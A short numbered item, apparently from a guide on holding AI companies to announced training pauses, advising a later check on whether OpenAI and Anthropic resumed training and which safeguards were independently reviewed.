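9. Put a date in the diary to look again after the publicity has faded. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could have thought the pause was still in force. For Anthropic, the date is January, when someone should ask whether pretraining has begun, which safeguards were ready first, and who outside the company has checked them.
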